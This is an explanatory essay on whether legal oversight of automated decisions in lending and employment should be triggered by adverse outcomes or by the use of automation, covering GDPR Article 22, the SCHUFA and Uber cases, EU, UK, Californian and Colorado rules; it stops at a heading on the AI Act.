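# Should oversight of AI decisions be triggered by observed harm or by the decision process?

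## Two ways to trigger oversight of an AI decision

Banks, employers and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. Many legal systems give the people affected some way to question the result, such as a right to reasons or to human review. Some of these laws protect a person because a decision went against her, while others protect her because a machine made the decision, whatever the result.

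Suppose a woman applies online for a €10,000 loan. The lender's software scores her application and refuses it within seconds, and no employee looks at it.

If she lived in the United States, the refusal would trigger a notice requirement under credit law. As the Federal Reserve Board (2011) summarised the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor must generally notify an applicant against whom it has taken "adverse action". That term covers a denial, a revocation, a change in the terms of existing credit, and a refusal to lend substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, that the applicant requested. The detailed rule, published by the federal consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, also provides for a statement of specific reasons. She would be owed the same notice if a loan officer, rather than software, had refused her. She would have no claim to it before the refusal, or if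 the software had approved the loan on the terms she wanted.

If she lived in Germany, she could also rely on Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which restricts significant decisions that software makes without human involvement. The restriction binds the lender before she fills in the form. It would not apply if an employee read her file carefully and then refused her for a bad reason.

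The American notice rule has a *harm trigger*, meaning that oversight starts only after a person has suffered an adverse outcome or damage. Oversight under the European restriction starts because of how a decision is made, whatever its outcome, which makes it a *process trigger*. Oversight here includes checks by the applicant herself, a reviewer inside the firm, a regulator or a court.

Each trigger covers cases the other misses. If a lender makes 100,000 automated loan decisions a year, a process trigger with no further conditions covers all of them, including approvals, while a harm trigger covers only refusals and offers on worse terms. If the lender then has staff make every decision instead, the process trigger covers none of them, but the harm trigger still covers every refusal.

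### Trigger, timing and remedy

Harm triggers have to wait for an outcome, but a process trigger often leads to a remedy that arrives just as late. What triggers a protection is separate from when it helps, so a process trigger does not necessarily protect people in advance.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, surveys 41 policies, 20 of which prohibit or restrict "solely" automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. The policies in Bahrain, Brazil, Québec and Uganda, and one American policy, allow all such decisions but attach safeguards. One of the most common safeguards is a right to have a person review the decision afterwards and consider changing it. The trigger is the same as in an outright ban, but the human gets involved after the decision is made rather than before.

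California's new rules go further and allow a business to choose between letting consumers opt out of an automated decision beforehand and letting them appeal it afterwards. According to the news site StateScoop, the rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover tools that replace human decision-making in "significant decisions", including lending. Businesses must notify consumers before or when they collect their data, and must offer ways to opt out. The law firm Lowenstein notes that a business need not offer the opt-out if consumers can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

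The protection a borrower receives is separate from what triggers it. A prohibition stops the lender from leaving the decision to software. An opt-out lets her ask for a person instead. With notice, she learns that software is at work or that the lender has refused her, and with an explanation, she learns why. In human review, a person reconsiders the decision, and damages compensate her for the harm it caused. A legislature can attach almost any of these protections to either trigger, though nobody can prohibit or opt out of a decision that has already happened.

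These remedies have different effects, and some are less useful than they seem. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, split the right to contest an automated decision into explanation, human intervention and appeal, and tested them separately on crowdsourced participants. Explanations and appeals made the process seem fairer to participants. Human oversight had no clear effect in that experiment, although a later study in the same dissertation did find one. But a process can seem fair without correcting errors, and Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act*, is sceptical that explanations will help correct them. If the lender uses a simple decision tree, an employee can trace each step from income and credit history to the refusal. With a complex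 model, the lender can offer only an approximate explanation produced afterwards, and Douglas argues that such approximations are too unreliable to show that a decision was unfair.

Human review can also switch off a process trigger. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) notes that if an employee decides a contested case afresh, the new decision is no longer solely automated, so the applicant loses the European safeguards for solely automated decisions. The legal article that lets her contest the software's refusal does not let her contest the employee's. A harm trigger would still apply to a second refusal, because it depends on the outcome rather than on how the decision was made.

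### Three meanings of "harm"

"Harm" can mean that a decision went against someone, that the decision was wrong, or that it caused a loss for which a court will order payment. Much confusion about harm triggers comes from switching between these meanings.

An *adverse outcome* is a decision that goes against the person, such as a refusal or worse terms. It may still be correct. Suppose the software refuses the borrower because her existing debts already take up nearly all of her income. The lender must refuse her under the EU's new directive on consumer credit, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026 according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Under the text from the Council of the European Union, a creditor may lend only where its assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet her obligations.

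*Wrongful harm is* loss caused by a mistaken or unlawful decision. The borrower's loss would be wrongful if she instead had a comfortable income and the software had mixed up her record with that of a namesake who defaulted. The letter she received might be word for word the same, and she could not tell from the outcome alone which of the two cases she was in.

Courts compensate an even narrower range of damage. If another bank lends her the same sum at the same rate the next morning, the mistake has caused her an evening's worry and perhaps no loss that a court would compensate. If she loses the deposit on a flat because the loan fell through, she can claim a specific sum, but she must still prove that the error caused the loss. She also needs a law that lets her sue. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, for instance, offers human review after an adverse outcome that software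 helped to produce, but creates no private right of action.

An AI decision can also wrongfully harm someone by granting what she asked for. Software may approve a loan that the borrower has no hope of repaying, leaving her worse off. The Council of the European Union's text of the directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent over-indebtedness. It also bars a lender from later cancelling the loan, or changing it to her detriment, on the ground that the lender did the assessment incorrectly, unless she knowingly hid or falsified information. A process trigger would cover this borrower on the day of the decision, but a harm trigger that starts with refusals would miss her.

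Anyone drafting a harm trigger has to pick one of these meanings, and only "adverse outcome" works for a right to contest. The lender's own records show an adverse outcome on the day it happens. The review is usually meant to find out whether that outcome was also wrongful, so a law that offered review only to people who were wrongly refused would need the result of the review to decide who could have one. If adverse outcomes trigger review, though, reviewers will spend much of their time confirming correct refusals.

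Two German cases show how much the two triggers can differ in practice. *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), reports a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing. The company was fined for not adequately explaining the refusals when the customers asked for reasons, not for the refusals themselves. *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, a notice on Berlin's website, records an earlier €300,000 fine against a Berlin bank for withholding understandable reasons for an automated refusal. The applicant had a good credit score and a high income, according to the National Centre for Personal Data Protection's *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*.

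The outcome was adverse in both cases, but it is harder to say whether it was wrongful. A lender may have lawful grounds for refusing a solvent customer, and an outsider could not tell without knowing the reasons. The companies broke a duty to explain the decision after making it, which applied because they had used automation. Still, the refusals led the customers to ask for an explanation.

### Mixed rules and the stakes threshold

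Few real rules use only one kind of trigger. The consumer credit directive uses both in one article. Where a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the Council of the European Union text gives the consumer the right to an explanation, to express her own view, and to have the creditor review both the assessment and the decision. These rights do not depend on the creditor refusing credit or on the software acting alone. The article's next paragraph applies when credit is refused. The creditor must tell the consumer without delay, refer her to debt advice where relevant and, if the assessment was automated, inform her of her right to human assessment and of how to contest the decision.

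Combining the two triggers makes some sense. A right triggered by the decision process is of little use to people who have never heard of it, and they are most likely to read a letter about it when they have just been refused. Elsewhere in the directive, the process alone is the trigger. Lenders must tell consumers when a personalised offer is based on automated processing, however attractive the offer.

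Software makes many decisions about people that nobody would want reviewed, such as which advertisement to show or which queue to put a phone call in. Legislators therefore usually also limit process triggers with a *stakes threshold*, a requirement that the decision be of a kind that matters enough. California's threshold is "significant decisions". The European regulation covers decisions that have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect a person.

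A stakes threshold differs from a harm trigger, although both concern consequences. Stakes belong to the type of decision, so a lender can judge them before the software runs. A loan decision, for example, matters a great deal to the applicant even if the loan is approved. Harm depends on an individual applicant's result, so it does not exist until there is one. On this reading, a stakes threshold narrows the range of decisions that a process trigger covers without changing the trigger itself.

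Actual laws are not always worded so clearly. A decision that "significantly affects" someone could mean a type of decision with high stakes, or one that has in fact badly affected this person. The preamble to the European regulation, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as its example and does not mention an automatic approval. The preamble is not binding and the refusal is only an example, but a court that treated it as a limit would turn a process rule into one that also requires an adverse outcome. The credit directive avoids this problem. Its review right has no stakes threshold because the legislature had already settled the question of stakes by limiting the directive to consumer credit.

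### Liability and safety regulation

The choice between the two triggers resembles the much older choice between liability and safety regulation. *Liability* is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. For example, a driver who injures a pedestrian may have to pay damages. *Safety regulation* sets requirements that people must meet before or during an activity, whether or not harm follows, such as the requirement that drivers have working brakes. Lending is subject to both. A lender may owe compensation for a loss it has caused, and the credit directive also requires lenders to keep records of how they assess applicants and prohibits them from tying assessment staff's pay to the number of applications accepted.

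The two triggers resemble liability and regulation in that the law either waits for a bad event or acts on the activity that might produce one. Economists have studied that choice for decades, most influentially Steven Shavell, who compared liability and regulation as ways of controlling risk. The match is not exact, though. A harm trigger can operate without liability in the strict sense, since a letter giving reasons for a loan refusal costs the lender little and compensates nobody. A right to human review is also weaker than a technical standard for the software.

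Oversight that waits for harm can still prevent mistakes, because a lender that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to avoid them. It can choose the cheapest way of doing so without an official telling it how. This only works if the harm comes to light. A borrower who is refused a loan may never learn that the software mistook her for somebody else, and a mistake that nobody notices costs the lender nothing. It also matters whether those responsible can pay, since a single software fault can repeat across 100,000 decisions and produce losses larger than a small lender's whole worth. Rules about the process do not depend on a victim coming forward or on the lender's ability to pay, but someone has to write them in advance, and writing them well requires knowing where the risk lies. The regulator may know less about it than the lender does, the lender may know less than the company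 that built the software, and possibly none of them knows very much.

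## Rights triggered by the use of automation

The best-known process trigger is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article protects a person only if their case passes several tests, and most disputes about it concern the scope of one of those tests.

### Article 22 step by step

For the article to apply to the borrower whose online application the software refused within seconds, there must have been a decision about her. This is seldom hard to show. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, advised that the word "decision" does little to limit the article's scope.

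The lender must also have made that decision solely by automated means. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national authorities meet, endorsed guidelines on this requirement in 2018. Under them, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant information. If an employee routinely passes on whatever the software produces, the decision remains solely automated.

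The decision must also have legal effects for her, or affect her "similarly significantly". Software that cancels a contract or withdraws a state benefit changes a person's legal position. A loan refusal usually does not, because nobody has a right to a loan. Her case therefore depends on the second test, and the preamble's example of an automatic credit refusal supports her.

If a loan applicant's case meets all these tests, the lender may not leave the decision to software unless automating it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it, or she has given explicit consent. A lender would naturally turn to the contract exception, but on a strict reading software is never necessary, because an employee could always have read her file instead. The 2018 guidelines are less strict, and give the example of an employer that receives tens of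 thousands of applications for one post and may need software to sift them.

Other protections still apply when an exception lifts the ban. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the borrower obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. For many borrowers, Article 22 therefore works as a right to contest automated decisions and does not prevent lenders from making them.

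### A prohibition or a right to object

Article 22 gives a person "the right not to be subject to" such a decision, and lawyers argued for years about what that means. On one reading, it is a right to object, much like the right to stop direct marketing, and the lender may automate the decision until the person objects. On the other, the lender may automate it only if an exception applies, even if the person never complains.

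The article's wording and its position next to the right to object favour the first reading, but its exceptions favour the second. One exception is explicit consent, which a lender would hardly need if it were free to automate the decision until the applicant objected.

The regulators' guidelines read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person takes any action, rather than as a right to object. Zwenne (2022), a set of Dutch lecture slides on profiling, reproduces the passage. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and one applicant in a hundred would object. Under a right to object, the lender could leave 99,000 of those decisions to software without needing an exception, whereas under a prohibition it would need an exception for all 100,000.

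In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the regulators in case C-634/21. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which can be breached even if no one invokes it. The case is better known for its ruling on credit scores.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores predicting whether a person will repay. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete some allegedly incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but treated the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision.

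That argument would have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would have escaped Article 22 because it made no decision, and the bank might have escaped it because an employee took the last step. The bank also could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The Court closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly. When a credit agency automatically calculates the probability that someone will repay, that calculation is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The Court left it to the German court to examine whether German law authorised the scoring.

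The ruling moved the trigger from the company that deals with the borrower to the company that scores her. It did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for these rights to apply. OQ's case was easy because the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The case is harder when a bank's staff weigh the score against income, savings and length of employment. The rights could apply at one such bank and not at another, without either bank knowing.

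### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far under Article 22. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the only larger GDPR fine is Ireland's €1.2 billion penalty against Meta for transferring users' data to the United States.

The case concerns events between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. If the software flagged possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Examples of suspected fraud included taking needless detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them (Stanciuc, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, 2026). Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, to a permanent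 one. The Dutch authority applied Article 22 because no human took any part in these decisions and a driver with a blocked account could not earn, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL.

The investigation began after 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. CNIL received the complaint in 2020, and the case passed to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

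In the 2026 decision, the authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that the published summary does not divide the fine between these two findings, so it is unclear how much of it was for the automation itself. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, below the legal maximum of 4%.

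The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the practices. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company calls the fine disproportionate. It told Sterling that few drivers were affected and that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. That figure covers one year of the period and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which Uber described as usually brief. Uber also denies ever automating a permanent deactivation.

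The authority did not have to show that Uber had treated any driver wrongly. On its reading of Article 22, Uber would have broken the law even if every driver its software flagged had cheated. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, objected that no human had looked at the decisions first, and Uber's denial concerns the same point. Because the dispute is about whether a person took part, one finding about how the system worked can settle thousands of cases at once. A wrongful dismissal dispute would be about detours and customer ratings, and each driver's case would need its own evidence.

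Harm still mattered. Drivers complained because they had lost income, and that loss made the decisions significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Enforcement was also slow. The fine came six years after the complaint and four years after the conduct ended, so the rule did little for the drivers it covered, even though it applied before any of them lost a day's work.

The fine will not compensate the drivers either. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped them obtain their data, told Sterling that it is preparing a class action for compensation. The drivers will have to show that they were harmed, because the Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to damages.

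A Dutch lawsuit from 2026 would extend Article 22 to far more of Uber's decisions. The foundation WIE International alleges that Uber breaches the article whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver to offer the ride to. No court has ruled on the claim. Each ride is a small matter, and a driver who misses one can take the next, but together these decisions determine the driver's whole income. Article 22 has no rule on whether to judge them singly or together.

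### The EU's proposed changes

While the Dutch authority was preparing its largest fine, EU legislators were debating whether to loosen the rule behind it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have rewritten Article 22 so that a significant decision "may" rest solely on automated processing where one of the conditions applies. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the decision.

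EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two forms can cover exactly the same decisions, but the choice matters in doubtful cases because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. EDRi also objected that the new contract test would greatly widen companies' discretion, which is a larger effect. In the lender's case, the test would rule out the strict argument that software is never necessary because an employee could have read the file. The contract exception would then cover most online lending.

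The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they resisted a separate proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. That proposal could have weakened Article 22 indirectly, because information would not have been personal data for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person. A firm that scored coded records for banks without knowing whose they were might then have fallen outside the GDPR, which would have removed some of the protection gained in the SCHUFA ruling.

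The member states, which negotiate in the Council, were more cautious than the Commission. Their first draft appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22 entirely, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The April 2026 text was a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from the member state then chairing the talks, describes it as keeping the "prohibition with limited exemptions". The note also points to a recital, a paragraph of the preamble, under which automation can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made another way. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), contains the same recital. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) recorded no further change to the recital or to Article 22.

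The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, identifies the text as document 14756/26. If the mandate keeps the June wording on this point, it keeps the prohibition but widens its main exception. A lender could rely on the contract exception more easily, but the borrower could still demand human intervention and contest the result. Before any of this becomes law, the European Parliament must adopt its own position, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects in February 2027, and the two institutions must then agree on a text.

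### Permission with safeguards

Britain has already gone further in loosening the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that have applied since February 2026. A British lender no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent before it leaves an ordinary loan decision to software. It still needs a general legal basis for using the applicant's data. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

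Britain has barely changed which decisions trigger the rules, but it has made larger changes to the rules that then apply. When a significant decision is made without meaningful human involvement, the lender must still tell the borrower about it, let her make representations, provide human intervention on request and let her contest the result. A borrower refused by software has much the same rights in Britain as in Germany, but the British lender needs no special justification for automating the decision. The British regulator therefore has less to enforce if nobody asks for a review.

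British ministers can also adjust the trigger by regulation. They may specify whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases, and whether particular decisions have a significant effect. This lets the law keep up with new kinds of software, but it also lets a government narrow the protection without a new Act of Parliament.

California had no general restriction on automated decisions to relax, and instead added new rules. These let a business choose between offering an opt-out and a human appeal. The advance notice must also explain why the business uses the tool and how the tool works.

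An opt-out helps applicants who distrust the software before they know the result, while an appeal helps only people who dislike the result. If a business chooses to offer the appeal, the process rule in effect becomes one that mostly helps people with adverse outcomes, and only the notice reaches everyone. The rules cover lending, but they may affect lenders less than that suggests, because California's privacy statute exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

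### Dismissal by software

Legislators have been more willing to extend the trigger at work, where one automated decision can end a person's income. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It makes no exception for contracts or consent, so a platform could not defend an automatic suspension by citing its terms of service. This requirement covers only decisions against the worker, so software may still reinstate a driver on its own.

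California's SB 947 concerns dismissal and discipline by ordinary employers. It follows an earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied primarily on the system, a human reviewer would have had to examine the output and gather other relevant information, such as a manager's evaluation or the employee's own work.

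This second level was meant to stop employers from adding a token human reviewer. A manager who only confirmed the software's recommendation would have failed it, because the bill would have required her to look for evidence beyond the software's output. Newsom objected to the bill's breadth, criticising its notice requirements for covering businesses that used even the most innocuous tools.

### What counts as human involvement

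A lender that wants to avoid Article 22 can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. If the lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and she spends 30 seconds on each, the work takes about 830 hours, or roughly half of one full-time job. Reading each file for 20 minutes would take about 33,000 hours, or some 20 full-time jobs. If the law treats both as human involvement, the lender can avoid the article for half a salary, and borrowers lose their right to contest decisions even though nobody has really read their applications.

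Most of the newer definitions try to prevent this. California's rules, the most specific, require the person to know how to interpret the software's output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have authority to change the decision. The British Act requires "meaningful" involvement, and decision-makers must consider how far profiling produced the result.

Such definitions help only if somebody can find out what the employee did. The lender's records may show the same name and click whether the employee spent 30 seconds or 20 minutes on a decision, and the borrower doesn't see those records. A court can sometimes reconstruct the process. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, and who disputed that its staff had properly reviewed the decisions. The court concluded that Uber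 had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. But the drivers had to sue and then appeal to get that answer, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants to know whether she has a right to a review.

Legislators can stop lenders from avoiding the rule with a token signature by dropping the word "solely", as Colorado has done with a test of "material influence". But the broader test is hard to limit. Even an employee who reads the borrower's file carefully may see a credit score from an agency's model, income figures that software extracted from payslips, and a summary that a language model wrote, any of which may influence her. On a broad reading, nearly all of the lender's 100,000 decisions would count, as would nearly all of every other lender's, and the trigger would no longer distinguish automated lending from lending in general.

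A broad trigger suits a notice requirement better than a right to review or a prohibition. Adding a sentence saying that software was used to 100,000 letters costs very little, but offering every recipient a 20-minute human review could cost as much as having staff make the decisions, if many people accepted.

An earlier draft of California's rules covered software whose output was a key factor in a human decision. After strong objections from business, the regulator narrowed the final version to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A lender is therefore outside the rules if its employees know how to read the output, analyse the rest of the file and have authority to depart from the recommendation, even if they almost always follow it.

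## Rights triggered by an adverse outcome

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Newer laws, such as Colorado's, give refused applicants more than an explanation, but unlike the lending rule, they depend on how much the software contributed to the decision.

### Adverse action notices

The regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must state its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not say merely that she fell short of its internal standards or a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the name of the agency that supplied it, a free copy, and an investigation of anything she disputes.

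If the credit agency confused her with her namesake, the notice cites a default she never had, the report shows where the default came from, and the agency must correct the error. But neither statute requires the lender to reconsider her application, so she has to reapply. If a lender violates the notice requirement, she can sue it for her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

### What Colorado repealed

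Colorado's first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, relied much more on a process trigger. Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about credit, jobs, housing and similar matters. Developers of these systems, and deployers, who used them to make decisions about people, had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year, even if nobody had complained. People who received an adverse decision also had rights, including the right to be given reasons, to correct their data and, where technically feasible, to appeal to a human.

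The law never took effect. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026 and passed it within two weeks, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The governor signed it on 14 May. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), a law-firm briefing written while the bill was pending, noted that it would drop the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the extensive risk assessments. The new law keeps rights after an adverse outcome in a different form and makes them its central provisions. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027.

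The repealed duties could have revealed a problem that refusal letters cannot. Suppose the lender's model refuses 40% of applicants from one ethnic group and 25% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Each refused applicant gets a letter that gives plausible reasons but doesn't reveal the gap. To find it, someone has to compare the lender's 100,000 decisions. But the old law would have made every deployer pay for such work, including those whose software treated people fairly, and "reasonable care" left them unsure how much testing was enough.

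Colorado's discrimination law still applies to these decisions. Under SB 26-189, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer in discrimination cases, and neither may use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

### Who qualifies under the new law

A Colorado borrower can use the new rights only if she suffered an adverse outcome and software materially influenced the decision. The law therefore combines a harm trigger with a condition on the decision process. If an employee refuses her a loan without using software, she is entitled only to the notice that federal law requires.

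The Colorado General Assembly defined an adverse outcome as a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces a person's access to an opportunity or service. The law covers lending, work, housing, insurance and a few other fields. Worse terms also count, but only if they are materially worse than those offered to similarly situated consumers and likely to limit the person's access. A borrower can easily recognise a refusal, but to recognise worse terms on a loan at 11%, she would need to know that people like her were paying 8%, which only the lender knows.

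Software materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and also affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking the applicant. This effect is hard to prove because nobody can observe what a loan officer would have decided without the score. To deal with this, the state attorney general's revised draft rules of 6 October presume influence if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The lender can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that its employee independently reviewed substantial information. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) is the US Chamber of Commerce's response to this draft.

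Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and discourages human review, because a careful officer who agrees with the software triggers it just as a careless one does. That is true, but the lender can rebut the presumption, which answers much of the objection. An officer who reads every file and one who approves whatever appears on the screen will both agree with a good model most of the time, so we can't distinguish them by how often they agree. Only the lender has records that might distinguish them, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the lender, although a lender that reviews carefully but keeps poor notes may lose.

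Some of the law's duties apply whether or not the outcome is adverse. A deployer must tell people in advance that it uses the software in decisions affecting them. The decision process triggers this notice, so the lender must give it to all 100,000 applicants, including those who get their loans. The notice contains very little information, and a prominent link near the application form is enough. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that Colorado requires the more detailed disclosure only after an adverse outcome, whereas California requires a fuller notice beforehand. Colorado also requires developers to document their systems' known risks and limitations for deployers, and requires both to keep records for three years.

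### From the refusal letter to human review

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to get more information about the system and the data, and how to use the rights to correction and review. A lender that already sends a federal adverse action notice can put all of this in the same letter.

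The attorney general's first draft of the rules, published in August as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require much more detail. The letter would have to give specific reasons and disclose any score the lender based them on. On request, the lender would also have to name each source of the data. For a borrower mistaken for someone with the same name, the name of a data broker could be the most useful thing she learns. Crenshaw says that businesses with complex chains of suppliers can't feasibly do this kind of tracing.

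Under the same draft, a deployer would break the disclosure rule if it could not explain how the software influenced the decision, or could not accurately give the main reasons. Suppose the lender refuses 30,000 of its 100,000 applicants. It does not know in advance which ones its model will refuse, so it would need a model whose decisions it can explain for all 100,000, including the 70,000 it approves. A duty triggered by harm would limit the choice of software before any harm had occurred.

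The borrower can also correct factual errors in the data behind the decision, such as the namesake's default, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Under the August draft, if she asked for reconsideration, the lender would have to repeat the decision with the corrected data and tell her the result, so she would not have to reapply.

If the facts are right but she thinks the decision is wrong, she can ask for meaningful human review. The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's limitations and main factors. The August draft adds that, where feasible, someone other than the original decision-maker should do the review. No automated decision tool may assist, and the lender must answer within 45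 days.

Even so, one of the draft's examples describes a very limited review. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. If the score was low because of somebody else's default, this review would confirm the mistake. In another example, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of past violations. The tenant sends evidence that investigators found her not at fault, and the reviewer has to consider it. The difference is that the tenant had seen the data and spotted what was missing, so she knew what to send.

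The deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. The August draft lists seven factors, including how serious and reversible the harm is, how large the deployer is and what one more review would cost. It requires the deployer to prove that a review would be unreasonable. If someone suffers a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing, the draft presumes that review is reasonable.

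If the lender's staff cost €30 an hour, a 20-minute review costs €10, which is hard to call unreasonable for a €10,000 loan. The limit is more likely to matter when the sums are small or very many people ask for a review. Reviewing all 30,000 refused applications would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six full-time staff.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Because SB 26-189 gives borrowers no right to sue, only the attorney general can act against a lender that sends no letter or offers only a token review. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a business 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the business acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional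 violations" while businesses adapt.

The attorney general may temporarily be unable to enforce the law at all. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, arguing among other things that it violated free speech, and the federal government joined on xAI's side. A magistrate judge then ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law or open investigations under it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described the order as pausing the whole law, not only its enforcement against xAI.

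The pause also covers SB 26-189 because the order extends to any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*. The order bars enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to request that injunction.

Those rules are due before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office held a hearing on 26 October, where the privacy group EPIC pressed for stronger protections. If the office issues the final rules in late December, xAI will have until late January to file, and the court will need time to decide. If a lender ignored a borrower's rights in early January, the borrower could then have no remedy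 under the law, because the order stops the only official who could act for the borrower. xAI may also have to rewrite its complaint, which challenges a duty that Colorado has since repealed.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

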